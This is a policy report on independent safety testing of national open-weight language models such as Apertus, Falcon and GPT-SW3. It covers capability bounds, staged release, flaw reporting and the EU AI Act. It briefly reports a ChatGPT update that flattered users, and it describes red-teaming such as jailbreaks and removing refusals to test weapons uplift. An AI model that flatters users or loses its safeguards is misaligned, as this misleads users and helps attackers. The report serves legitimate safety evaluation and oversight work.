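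The bound is most convincing for GPT-SW3. Its largest version used about a hundredth of the compute of Apertus 1.0 70B and scored slightly below a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series on general tests. An attacker would have little reason to choose it over the many stronger models available for download.

Compute is a poor guide to capability when models are closer in compute or come from different years. Apertus 1.5 8B used about a seventh of the compute of Apertus 1.0 70B but scored only 1.4 points lower on WMDP. Developers keep getting more from the same amount of training, so Falcon 180B's compute doesn't show what the smaller, newer Falcon models can do.

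Benchmark scores are more direct evidence. On WMDP, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 0.4 points below Llama 3.3 70B. The test has nearly 4,000 questions, so chance alone gives each score a margin of about 1.6 points either way, and the two models are effectively tied. People could already download Llama 3.3, which suggests that Apertus adds little to the hazardous knowledge available.

### Where the bound fails

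The bound requires the national model to be no better than the comparison model at the particular thing an attacker needs, and general ability is an imperfect guide to that. Qwen3.5 9B scored 94.1% on a test of finding information in very long documents, compared with 65.9% for Apertus 1.5 70B, but it scored almost 11 points lower than Apertus on WMDP. Someone who used the long-document test to set the bound would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for the scientific knowledge that WMDP tests.

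Specialised training data could cause similar surprises. A model with modest general scores might do well in virology if its builders had included many papers on the subject. OpenAI's study gives some reassurance. OpenAI had roughly halved several collections of biological training data for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as the company's o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction. So biological skill seems to follow general ability to some extent, although one comparison between two models from the same company can't establish that. Outsiders can search Apertus's published training data for unusual concentrations of specialised material, but they can't do this for Falcon.

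National models are also meant to be better than others in certain languages. When bilingual judges rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 77.1%, compared with 3.5% for EuroLLM 22B and zero for Ministral 3 8B. Tests of those other models therefore cannot establish an upper limit on how well Apertus would write propaganda or fraudulent messages in Romansh. The developers did test both generations of Apertus for disinformation in smaller languages, and common detection programs still identified the text as machine-written. The lack of comparable models in Romansh matters less for weapons, since most technical material is available in English.

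Attackers can also change a model after publication. For example, further training might reduce the weakness with output formats that Orange Cyberdefense found. Tools can have a similar effect without retraining. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and the use of a web browser. Better browsers and agent software will make old models more useful too, so a bound that holds today may need checking again next year.

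Testers have to treat both models alike. If they remove the safeguards from Apertus and give it a browser, they should do the same with Llama. They would need another reference model for image tasks, because Apertus 1.5 can examine a photograph of a failed experiment while Llama 3.3 handles only text. Qwen3-VL 8B is a candidate, since it scored 53.9% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, compared with 44.2% for Apertus 1.5 70B.

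A more serious problem is that many reference models have had little published testing. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta reported evaluating its Llama models for weapons risks but did not publish the methods or results, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. Neither Meta nor Alibaba appears to have tested its models with the safeguards removed. If Apertus scores the same as Llama 3.3, that is therefore evidence that it adds little marginal risk, but only weak evidence that it is safe. Gpt-oss would be a better reference because it has been thoroughly tested, and outsiders could run the same tests on it and Apertus.

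Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on marginal risk. If each developer publishes a model slightly better than the last and points out how small the difference is, open-weight models could become dangerous without any single release looking like a large step.

In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Zhang cites this estimate, and the International AI Safety Report repeated it in 2026. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having high biological capability, meaning that it might give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the lag held for biology, the best open-weight models would have reached that level between January and July 2026.

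This calculation is rough because the lag comes from general benchmarks and may differ for biology. It also concerns the best open-weight models, which the three national models are not claimed to match. As the best downloadable models improve, a national model is less likely to add anything to what is already available, but it also becomes harder to give an absolute assurance based on those models.

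The inventory contains no WMDP score for any Falcon model, but outsiders could take this first step for the newest ones. Putting 4,000 multiple-choice questions to Falcon-H1 34B should take no more than a day on one rented accelerator, at about $72. If the model scored clearly below Llama 3.3 70B, specialists would have a reason to focus on other models. If it scored higher, the bound would not apply, and someone would have to pay for the harder tests.

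## Whether the findings come in time

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can correct a reported fault for every user within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had started to flatter them. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later, and nobody outside the company could keep using the faulty one. The publisher of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, so it matters much more whether outsiders find a fault before or after publication.

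### What a publisher can do after release

The most thorough remedy is a corrected version, but it can take a long time. Some users called the first Apertus unusable within weeks of its release, and version 1.5 came out 325 days after the first. On the download page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI now promises new weights at least twice a year and advises users to replace their copies every six months, partly for privacy. When someone asks it to delete personal data, it changes the filters on its training data, which doesn't affect weights that people already have. It had promised an output filter for the first Apertus to handle such requests sooner, but it released version 1.5 without one.

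A publisher can also warn users. Anyone who downloads Apertus from the official page has to share an email address and username, and Xu and colleagues say the team uses these to reach users with updates. People who get the model elsewhere are not on that list. For example, andreasmartin's *apertus-v1.5-8b-text*, a text-only conversion of the smaller model, has its own download page, and people who download it there may never receive a warning from the Swiss team.

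Finally, the publisher can take down the official copy. That stops new downloads from the official page but does not affect existing copies, and Ibrahim reported more than four million downloads of Apertus in its first year. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody shared them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but the model stayed in circulation.

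Some people use Apertus through hosted services, where corrections can spread faster because the operator can replace the model or add a filter for all its users at once. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), one such service offered version 1.5 from the day of its release, and CSCS launched another for Swiss academics. But each operator has to make the correction separately. Xu and colleagues measured the 70B model's speed at five outside providers and on their own machines, so a correction would have to reach at least six operators.

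The usefulness of a late finding depends on who would cause the harm. If Apertus gives bad medical advice, a clinic that learns of the fault can update the model or stop using it. But an attacker can keep the old copy of a model that turns out to help with weapons, and a public warning would show attackers which version to keep.

### How long outsiders have taken

The table gives the delay between a model's release and some of the findings about it. Where only the month of a finding is known, the delay is a range.

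| Finding | Model released | Date of finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatticeFlow AI's jailbreak test of Apertus 1.0 | 2 September 2025 | 2 September 2025 | None |
| AIAL's audit of the Apertus 1.5 data summary | 24 July 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 days |
| Liip's test of Apertus 1.5 in the Zurich chatbot | 24 July 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 14 days |
| drhyrum's jailbreak of Falcon 40B | Late May 2023 | August 2023 | 10 to 14 weeks |
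| The developers' technical report on Apertus 1.5 | 24 July 2026 | October 2026 | 10 to 14 weeks |
| AIAL's audit of the Apertus 1.0 data summary | 2 September 2025 | January 2026 | 17 to 22 weeks |

The 12 days become 22 if AIAL's earlier release date is right. AIAL also notes that the developers last updated the data summary on 17 July, a week before they announced the model. They may have uploaded the files before the announcement, which would explain the different dates.

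On release day, the developers said the technical report would follow "in the coming weeks". The finished report includes a speed measurement from 16 September, so that version came out at least 54 days after the release. The developers may have shared an earlier draft, but there is no sign of one.

That delay matters because the developers already had some of the report's results when they released the model. For example, they had found that Apertus 1.5 consistently warned users about harmful health advice in every language they tried except Serbian. A Serbian speaker who read the download page in July would have found only a general warning that the model could be inaccurate or biased, and would have had to wait until autumn for the specific finding.

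The table probably makes outsiders look faster than they are, because it includes only reported faults. The inventory contains no outside safety test of Falcon H1R, which TII released in January 2026, or of GPT-SW3, which anyone has been able to download since November 2023. By mid-November 2026, the wait for a test had reached ten months for Falcon H1R and three years for GPT-SW3.

### Why a weapons test takes longer

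A reader needs a public document, the official template and a scoring method to audit a data summary. AIAL took at least four months to publish its audit of the first Apertus, while doing its initial research, but only 12 days to audit the second. The lab probably spent much of the first audit developing the method, which it could then reuse.

Testing whether a model can help with weapons takes far more preparation. Testers need money, specialists, legal advice and access to secret questions before they can start. An uplift trial takes even longer, because testers must also recruit several hundred volunteers and wait for them to finish.

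A group that does this once will need months. If it takes six months, and the Apertus team keeps its promise of two releases a year, the results will always describe a version the team has already replaced. They would still be useful, because the developers built version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, but someone would have to check whether the new training had changed the answer. A permanent team with its own questions could repeat the test on each version much faster, as AIAL did with its audit.

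Even developers can run out of time to test a model before releasing it. Xu and colleagues planned to use INTIMA, a test of how models respond to users who seek companionship from them, but did not finish preparing it before they released their model.

### When a late finding does little damage

A late finding matters less if the model adds little to what attackers can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) accept that publishers cannot take a model back, but argue that this doesn't by itself make publication harmful. They say a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with closed models, search engines and other open models.

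Their method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend against the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties. Criminals wrote fraudulent emails long before language models existed, for example, and spam filters can block these emails whether a person or a model wrote them. If somebody discovered in 2026 that an old Falcon model writes good fraudulent emails, the three-year delay would probably have done little damage.

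To see when delay matters, suppose a model adds one unit of harm a month until attackers can get an equally useful model elsewhere.

| Situation | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| Hosted model; outsiders find the fault after 3 months and the company fixes it at once | 3 units |
| Open-weight model; an equally useful one appears after 12 months | 12 units |
| Open-weight model; an equally useful one was already available | 0 units |

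In the second row, the total is 12 whether outsiders report the fault in the first month or the eleventh, unless the report helps people defend themselves. For instance, it might let a software company repair a flaw that the model had learned to exploit. A test before publication could have prevented all 12 units. In the third row, even a long delay in reporting causes no harm.

Given the capability bound, GPT-SW3 almost certainly belongs in the third row for weapons and cyberattack, and Apertus probably does too. The newest Falcon models need testing before anyone can place them.

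The Apertus team applied similar reasoning to its own findings. It released the model despite the Serbian health-advice problem because Xu and colleagues judged the model better in this respect than other commonly used open-weight models. They reached the same conclusion on false statements about private individuals. In most languages the model rejected the suggestion that a person had been involved in a made-up lawsuit, but it did so less reliably in Serbian.

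Critics of the marginal-risk argument can point out that it depends on tests of both the national model and its alternatives, and that those tests are missing. Kapoor and colleagues themselves reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most of it did not establish how much risk open models added. That lack of evidence weakens confident claims of safety as much as confident claims of danger. Small additions to risk can also accumulate over many releases, as OpenAI's researchers warned in their study of gpt-oss.

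The argument is also stronger for misuse by attackers than for harm to ordinary users. An attacker who cannot get Apertus will download Llama instead, so Llama is the right comparison. But a Swiss canton might choose Apertus because it is Swiss, and might otherwise have kept its human translators. In that case, the release adds the full risk of a bad translation for the residents who depend on it, even if many similar models exist. State sponsorship makes such adoption more likely, so late findings about reliability and privacy can matter more for a national model than for an ordinary open-weight one.

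### GPT-2 and the idea of staged release

A publisher can avoid some of these problems with a staged release, which gives selected outsiders access to a model before everyone else. The best-known example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, 264 days after the first.

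OpenAI also let four academic partners study larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) published the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave text from the full version an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. The Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda. OpenAI released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

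Releasing the model in stages gave outsiders time to study smaller versions while OpenAI could still hold back the full one. But a larger model may have abilities that a smaller one lacks, so the early public tests could not rule out new dangers in the full version. OpenAI's control was also temporary. In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University announced that they had built their own version of the full model for about $50,000.

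### The GPT-SW3 pre-release

AI Sweden restricted who could get the weights of its GPT-SW3 models. In January 2023, Gillblad invited people to apply for them (*GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, 2023). He was concerned that the models could generate hateful or misleading text and might contain sensitive information and biases from their training data. Applicants had to promise to share what they learned with AI Sweden and the wider community, and not to use the models harmfully.

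The offer was open to organisations and individuals in the Nordic language-technology community. AI Sweden required each applicant to accept a licence and checked every application by hand. It asked participants to report what worked and what didn't, through an online chat group or a named contact, and announced workshops for solving problems together. Ekgren and colleagues write that the aim was to collect information about the models' behaviour, flaws and limitations before deciding whether to publish them openly.

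AI Sweden opened the models to everyone on 16 November 2023, 297 days (almost ten months) after the announcement. Ekgren and colleagues describe the restricted phase as lasting about six months. Part of the difference may be because the models came out in stages. According to Sahlgren's slides, *Building GPT-SW3*, AI Sweden released six base models between January and March and added four versions trained to follow instructions in April. Testers therefore had those four for at most about seven and a half months before the public release, or about six and a half if they arrived at the end of April.

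AI Sweden has published very little of the feedback. Ekgren and colleagues report in one sentence that the phase "showed no significant flaws or adversarial effects". Sahlgren's slides quote two participants, who were both complimentary. One thanked AI Sweden for making language models more widely available, and the other stressed the value of models that government bodies could run on their own premises. In *Open release of GPT-SW3*, Sahlgren (2023) writes that the feedback led AI Sweden to consider open publication "the natural next step".

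The main change was in access. AI Sweden at first limited the models to approved researchers, but by the end it allowed anyone to modify them and build commercial products with them. None of these accounts mentions a change to the weights that came from a participant's report. AI Sweden added the instruction-following versions during the phase but does not attribute them to the feedback.

This was a reasonable trial of a research model, but not much of a safety test. AI Sweden chose the participants, most of whom presumably applied because they wanted to use a Nordic model, and there is no sign that it asked any of them to look for help with weapons or hacking. Readers can't tell whether "no significant flaws" reflects thorough testing or ordinary use without knowing how many people took part and what they tried. The participants also held the weights themselves, so one careless or dishonest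 user could have leaked them, as happened with Llama.

### Early access to Apertus 1.5

The Apertus team did much more before it published version 1.5. After each candidate version was manually evaluated, the head of safety and security recommended whether to publish it. According to Xu and colleagues, a single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release. They do not mention any candidate being blocked.

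The team also gave its three outside safety testers, Orange Cyberdefense, the Cyber-Defence Campus and Spiez Laboratory, copies of the model with refusals removed. The Campus looked at the model's overall risk as well as hacking. Xu and colleagues do not say how long the three had for testing, and they give a separate result only for Orange Cyberdefense. Their only statement about the company's and the Campus's hacking tests together is that the safety team judged none of the findings increased the risk.

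The missing result from Spiez Laboratory matters most. The developers' review left out the manufacture of biological and nuclear weapons, both of which were part of the laboratory's assignment. If the laboratory completed that work, Switzerland had a specialist state test of an open-weight model before release without having a dedicated testing office. The public cannot tell whether the laboratory finished, ran out of time or tested only part of the subject.

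The team has said more about another group, the 15 organisations that received both models one month before the release to check whether they were ready for use. These organisations involved about 50 engineers and other experts. OnPrem.ai found the faulty tool configuration during this exercise. Infomaniak, a Swiss hosting company, contributed software for processing images and audio. While reviewing it, the developers noticed that processing several files together changed how the model read them, so the software now processes each file separately.

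These faults have nothing to do with weapons, but a month of early access let outsiders find problems that the developers had missed and could fix before anyone downloaded the faulty version. A month is long by current standards, since AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How close these arrangements come to a test before release

The three cases differ mainly in what outsiders tested and how much the public learned.

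| | GPT-2 | GPT-SW3 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had early access | Four academic partners | Approved Nordic users | One security company and two federal bodies, for safety |
| Time before full release | Up to 264 days | Up to 297 days | Not stated for the safety testers |
| Dangerous uses that outsiders examined | Extremist propaganda | None reported | Hacking and weapons |
| Published results | The partners' findings | A one-sentence verdict and two compliments | The developers' summary of the hacking test |
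| Who decided to publish | OpenAI | AI Sweden | The Apertus project |

Apertus comes closest to a state test. Specialists, including two government bodies, received modified copies before publication, when the developers could still have stopped the release. GPT-2 had the best public record, although its partners were studying a much less capable model. GPT-SW3 may have had the longest early-access phase, but a long phase is of little use without a defined task. No comparable early access for outside safety testers is known for Falcon.

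In all three cases the builder chose the testers, judged their findings and decided whether to publish. The Apertus evaluation could block a release only because the project had agreed to let it. AISI has no veto either, but it can publish its own assessment of a model. The Apertus team could easily have given its safety testers the same independence by telling the public how long they had for testing and letting them publish a summary on release day. The detailed questions could have stayed secret, and users would have learned in July what the testers thought, instead of reading the developers' account in October.

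## Who acts on what outsiders find

The builders of GPT-2, GPT-SW3 and Apertus gave outsiders early access and then decided what to do about the findings. Builders normally still make that decision after a model is published. An outsider who finds a fault in a national model can publish the finding or retrain a private copy, but only the builder can replace the official version.

### From a report to a correction

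The tester reports the finding to someone who can use it, and that person repeats the test to confirm the fault. The builder then decides whether to repair the model. If it does, it has to produce a new version and notify the people who run the old one. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of findings (0.8^5 = 0.33) would lead to a correction that users know about. The 80% is invented, but a finding can easily get lost even when every step usually works.

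Confirming a fault is harder in a model than in ordinary software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, notes that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. If a model gives a dangerous answer in three out of a hundred attempts, its builder has to decide whether that counts as a fault.

Training data can help explain a confirmed fault. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text search index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in Apertus's training data. A tester who gets a suspicious passage from the model can use such an index to check whether the passage appears in that part of the training data.

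AIAL's audits of Apertus's training-data summaries led to little change. AIAL published its first assessment in January 2026. When it reassessed the summary on 30 March, the developers had not updated it since 1 September 2025. They published a new summary for version 1.5 in July. AIAL gave the document as a whole the same scores as before, including 70% for correctness, and the score for the clarity of the general information stayed at 47.62%.

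The developers may have considered these points too minor to fix, since the first summary had scored so well overall. They did fix the tool configuration problem that OnPrem.ai reported, which would have prevented companies from relying on the model to use software tools. Developers have more reason to fix faults that stop people from using a model than faults that users don't notice.

### Proposals for reporting flaws

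Software companies have a standard procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the company repairs it, and they then publish the details. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have one. Longpre and colleagues consider flaw reporting for AI "decades behind".

One comparison covered 12 existing reporting systems. The four run by or for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about those companies' own products. The other eight accept reports about any system, including national models. One of the eight belongs to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps people who find security flaws handle them together with the software's makers.

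Only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms range from seven fields to 53, and many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues interviewed did not know what reporting options existed. A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on several models may have to fill in a different form for each developer, because developers rarely pass reports to their competitors.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to replace this duplication with one form that has six required fields. It can produce a report that other organisations' software can read. The tester can download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and others, informed the decision to accept reports of every kind of flaw, including those unrelated to security.

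*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends standard report templates, rules of engagement for testers, and coordination centres where organisations subscribe to the subjects that concern them. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3". Similarly, the makers of the more than 100 models derived from Apertus could subscribe to reports about Apertus. FLARE-AI does not yet track flaws from a model into its derivatives, and Longpre and colleagues leave this for future work.

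FLARE-AI is a demonstration at an early stage of adoption. CERT/CC, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped to develop it, and several of that group have committed to connect to it. Hugging Face could be the most useful recipient of reports about the three national models because it hosts all their download pages. None of the models' builders is among the 32 organisations that Longpre and colleagues consulted. No one has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

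Legal protection for testers has also advanced. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, launched a standard promise of legal protection that organisations can make to people who test their AI systems in good faith (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research.

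Such a promise matters less for open weights, since the developer can't cut off a tester's access. It also can't protect anyone from a law on weapons information, because a developer can waive only its own claims.

### Where each builder takes reports

The download page for Apertus 1.5 lists a contact page and an email address that Swiss AI also gives for removing personal data or copyrighted text. It lists no separate contact for dangerous findings and no response time. The team also keeps code in public repositories, where outsiders can normally report faults publicly. Counting those reports would not show how the team handles the ones it receives by email or from partners. The known repairs came from companies with early access and from complaints by users of the first version.

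The privacy filter is a clearer test of whether the team keeps its promises. The promised file would contain hash values, which are codes a program computes from each personal detail, so it would not have to list names. But anyone could compute the codes for a list of likely names and check them against the file, which might reveal who had asked for deletion.

According to Swiss AI's download page for the larger model, *Apertus 70B 2509*, no output filter was available yet in late July 2026, almost 11 months after the first release. Swiss AI told users there to check back regularly and to apply the filter every six months.

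TII gives a general contact address on the download page for Falcon 40B. The jailbreak report that drhyrum filed in 2023 shows no reply from TII, although the company may have responded privately or changed later models without saying why. A tester who needs to know whether TII received a report should ask for written acknowledgement.

GPT-SW3 has a named contact, Jonas Lind, who leads AI Sweden's research on language understanding. But AI Sweden says that the model is not a product and that the organization lacks the resources to provide support. It directs users to a group on the chat service Discord and a community on Hugging Face. Members of these groups can help someone run the model or warn other users, but they can't issue an official correction. A tester who reports a flaw can't count on AI Sweden to retrain the model, which dates from 2023.

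### Findings too dangerous to publish

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets one of these models to supply a missing step for making a toxin. If the tester posted that prompt in a public repository, attackers would learn which model to download and what to ask it.

In coordinated disclosure, the tester usually withholds details of a flaw only until the software company has released a fix and users have had time to install it. But attackers can keep an old copy of an open-weight model, so the tester may have to withhold the details for as long as that copy remains useful, which could be years.

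The safest first message gives only the model's name, its version and the general type of danger, with a request for a secure way to send the rest. FLARE-AI can help by letting a tester write and save a report without storing it on a central server. But its only automatic stop is for child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence, so a tester with a weapons finding has to choose the recipients carefully.

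Two Swiss agencies could plausibly receive outsiders' findings. Spiez Laboratory has the expertise to judge a chemical, biological or nuclear finding, and it had early access to Apertus 1.5. The Federal Office for Cybersecurity accepts reports of software vulnerabilities and would be a better choice for a finding about hacking.

In Sweden, findings about hacking would naturally go to the National Cyber Security Centre. The Swedish Defence Research Agency studies chemical, biological and nuclear threats, so its specialists could judge whether a model's answer was dangerous. In the UAE, the obvious choice is the Cyber Security Council, which runs the new testing laboratory. The UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime punishes spreading false news online, so testers there have another reason to report privately first.

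None of these bodies is known to have a dedicated channel for reporting findings about language models. A tester might reach an official who doesn't understand the report or can't accept classified details from a member of the public. CERT/CC takes anonymous reports about any system, but it specialises in security flaws. Britain's AISI has more suitable expertise, though telling a foreign government first could be awkward for a researcher paid by the state that sponsored the model.

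### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies and institutions that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which it presumes to pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities.

Below that level, suppliers of open models are partly exempt. LatticeFlow AI explains that they still have to publish a training-data summary and adopt a copyright policy, but need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. None of the remaining duties requires them to test whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The EU rules therefore do little to replace government testing of a typical national model.

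Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption. Their suppliers must evaluate them, reduce the risks and protect the weights from theft. The law, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires them to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

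A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories submit a safety report before release, which covers external evaluations among other things. The code also has a transparency chapter for less powerful models. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, writes that signatories must publish contact information.

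The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the Apertus team has not signed the code, but it also links to a document called "our Code of Practice". Someone who saw only the link might wrongly assume that the team had accepted the official commitments. The summary also names no EU representative, but the exemption for open models also covers that requirement.

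Under Article 90 of the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An outsider could therefore take a finding to a panel member and try to persuade the panel to act. The Commission can also classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

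The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a supplier to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall would not reach existing copies of open weights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

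These rules apply differently to the three models. Sweden is in the EU, but GPT-SW3's largest version took about 8 × 10^22 operations to train. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model, so the rules may not cover GPT-SW3. If they do, its builders have until 2 August 2027 to comply, because they released it before the duties began in August 2025.

Apertus is built outside the EU, but its builders placed version 1.5 on the EU market on 14 July 2026, according to that version's summary. The larger model is below the threshold for systemic risk, but repeated updates could push it above. Swiss AI made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 on another two trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that added 8.4 × 10^23 operations to the first version's 6.74 × 10^24, for a total of about 7.6 × 10^24. Three more updates of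 the same size would bring the total to 10.1 × 10^24, just over the threshold. At two updates a year, the team could reach it in early 2028 without training a larger model.

TII is also outside the EU, but the Act's introductory text lists direct download as one way to place a model on the market, so the duties probably apply to the Falcon models TII released in January 2026. It is less clear whether TII's licence and use policy meet the law's definition of a free and open-source licence. The Commission can threaten TII's access to the European market, but it would have trouble collecting a fine from an Emirati state body with no assets in Europe.

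The Commission supervises the models themselves, so the Swedish authorities named in June would not necessarily decide such cases. A Swedish tester could complain to a national authority, which might have to pass the complaint on to the AI Office. Companies that build products on a model have the right to complain directly to the AI Office.

### Who pays the testers

Longpre and colleagues distinguish between tests by a developer, by its contractors and by independent third parties. Many arrangements are harder to classify. Orange Cyberdefense did not build Apertus, but it received the model at the builders' invitation, and the builders published the summary of its results. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI assessments, began as a spin-off from ETH Zurich, one of the model's two main builders. Either company may have done excellent work, but readers should know about these ties before treating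 its findings as independent.

AIAL has a more convincing claim to independence from Apertus. It belongs to a university in another country, uses a published scoring method and gave the second version a poor grade soon after praising the first. But auditing a document costs much less than testing for weapons risks, so we can't assume that a laboratory that needs a large contract would be as independent.

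A small country may also have few experts who did not help to build its model. The download page for the first Apertus lists about 100 authors, including Florian Tramèr, whose group at ETH Zurich studies attacks on machine-learning systems. The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano also took part, according to the Università della Svizzera italiana, one of its parent institutions. If the Swiss government asked the country's leading specialists whether Apertus was safe, it could easily be asking people who helped to build it.

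Sweden has a similar problem because the research programme WASP, a partner in GPT-SW3, funds AI research at several leading universities. In the UAE, the state funds both TII and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which has also developed language models. The university's researchers would be formally independent of TII, but they might still hesitate to embarrass another state institution.

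Excluding everyone connected to a model would lose useful knowledge, because its builders know which data they filtered, which tests failed and where the model behaves oddly. They can explain this to a tester without choosing the questions or approving the report. A government could also use foreign testers. For example, a Swedish group could test Switzerland's Apertus while a Swiss group tested the next Swedish model, and neither would need permission once the weights were public.

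A testing laboratory that hopes for another contract from the model's builder has a reason to soften its report. The ministry that sponsored the model also has an interest in a good result. A research council or parliamentary audit body could instead pay the laboratory a fixed fee, under a contract that guarantees its right to publish everything that isn't dangerous.

### What a government without testers can do

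A government can get some of an AISI's functions without building another one. The table compares four cheaper arrangements. The costs are illustrative and assume that a specialist costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, and that a machine with eight accelerators costs $576 a day, as in the earlier estimate.

| | Paid laboratory | University group | Reporting office | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
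| Rough cost | $166,000 per version | $1.2 million a year | $400,000 a year | One laboratory test per version |
| Tests dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes, but may lack weapons expertise | No | Through the required report |
| Tests before release | If the builder gives early access | If the builder gives early access | No | Yes |
| Tests systematically | For versions in the contract | Yes | No | Yes |
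| Tells the authorities | If the contract requires it | By agreement | Yes | If the report goes to them |
| Can secure a change | No | No | By persuasion | Yes |

The laboratory estimate covers three specialists for three months, plus four weeks of machine time. That could pay for question sets, tests without safeguards and some hacking exercises, but not for an uplift trial or the intensive retraining that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. SecureBio, a specialist organisation, supplied part of the assessment of that model. Governments can buy such help too. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical assistance with AI safety, including risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

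A standing university group costs more because it employs people between releases. The estimate covers five specialists and a machine all year. The group could keep its own test questions secret and reuse them on every version. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* promises regular updates with steadily growing capabilities, so the group would have enough work. It would still need help from a government laboratory with access to classified weapons information. In Switzerland, the group should probably not belong to EPFL or ETH Zurich.

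A confidential reporting office with two staff would help testers who already have a finding. The staff would acknowledge each report, find a cleared specialist to check it, and tell the builder and the relevant ministry. CERT/CC shows that a university can provide a similar service for software security. If the office only waits for reports, it would learn nothing about a model that nobody tests, so it makes little sense as a government's only measure.

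The state can have the most influence by making release conditional on an outside report. It already funds the model, so it could add this requirement to the grant agreement instead of passing a new law. The ETH Board could do this for Apertus, Vinnova for a future Swedish model, and the UAE's Advanced Technology Research Council for TII. The Apertus team has shown that a review with the power to block a release can work, although its own staff ran that review.

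Whether the condition worked would depend on its details. If the builder can choose the laboratory, it may choose a lenient one. If the agreement requires a report but doesn't specify who reads it or what result would stop the release, the builder could publish the model despite a serious warning. The agreement should also cover updates, because otherwise the builder could avoid the test by calling a new model a minor revision.

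Two laboratory tests a year and a reporting office for Apertus would cost about $732,000, roughly 7% of the $10 million expected for CAISI in 2026. A release condition would come three years too late for GPT-SW3. Sweden could spend the money on a single test of the published model or save it for the next model it funds.
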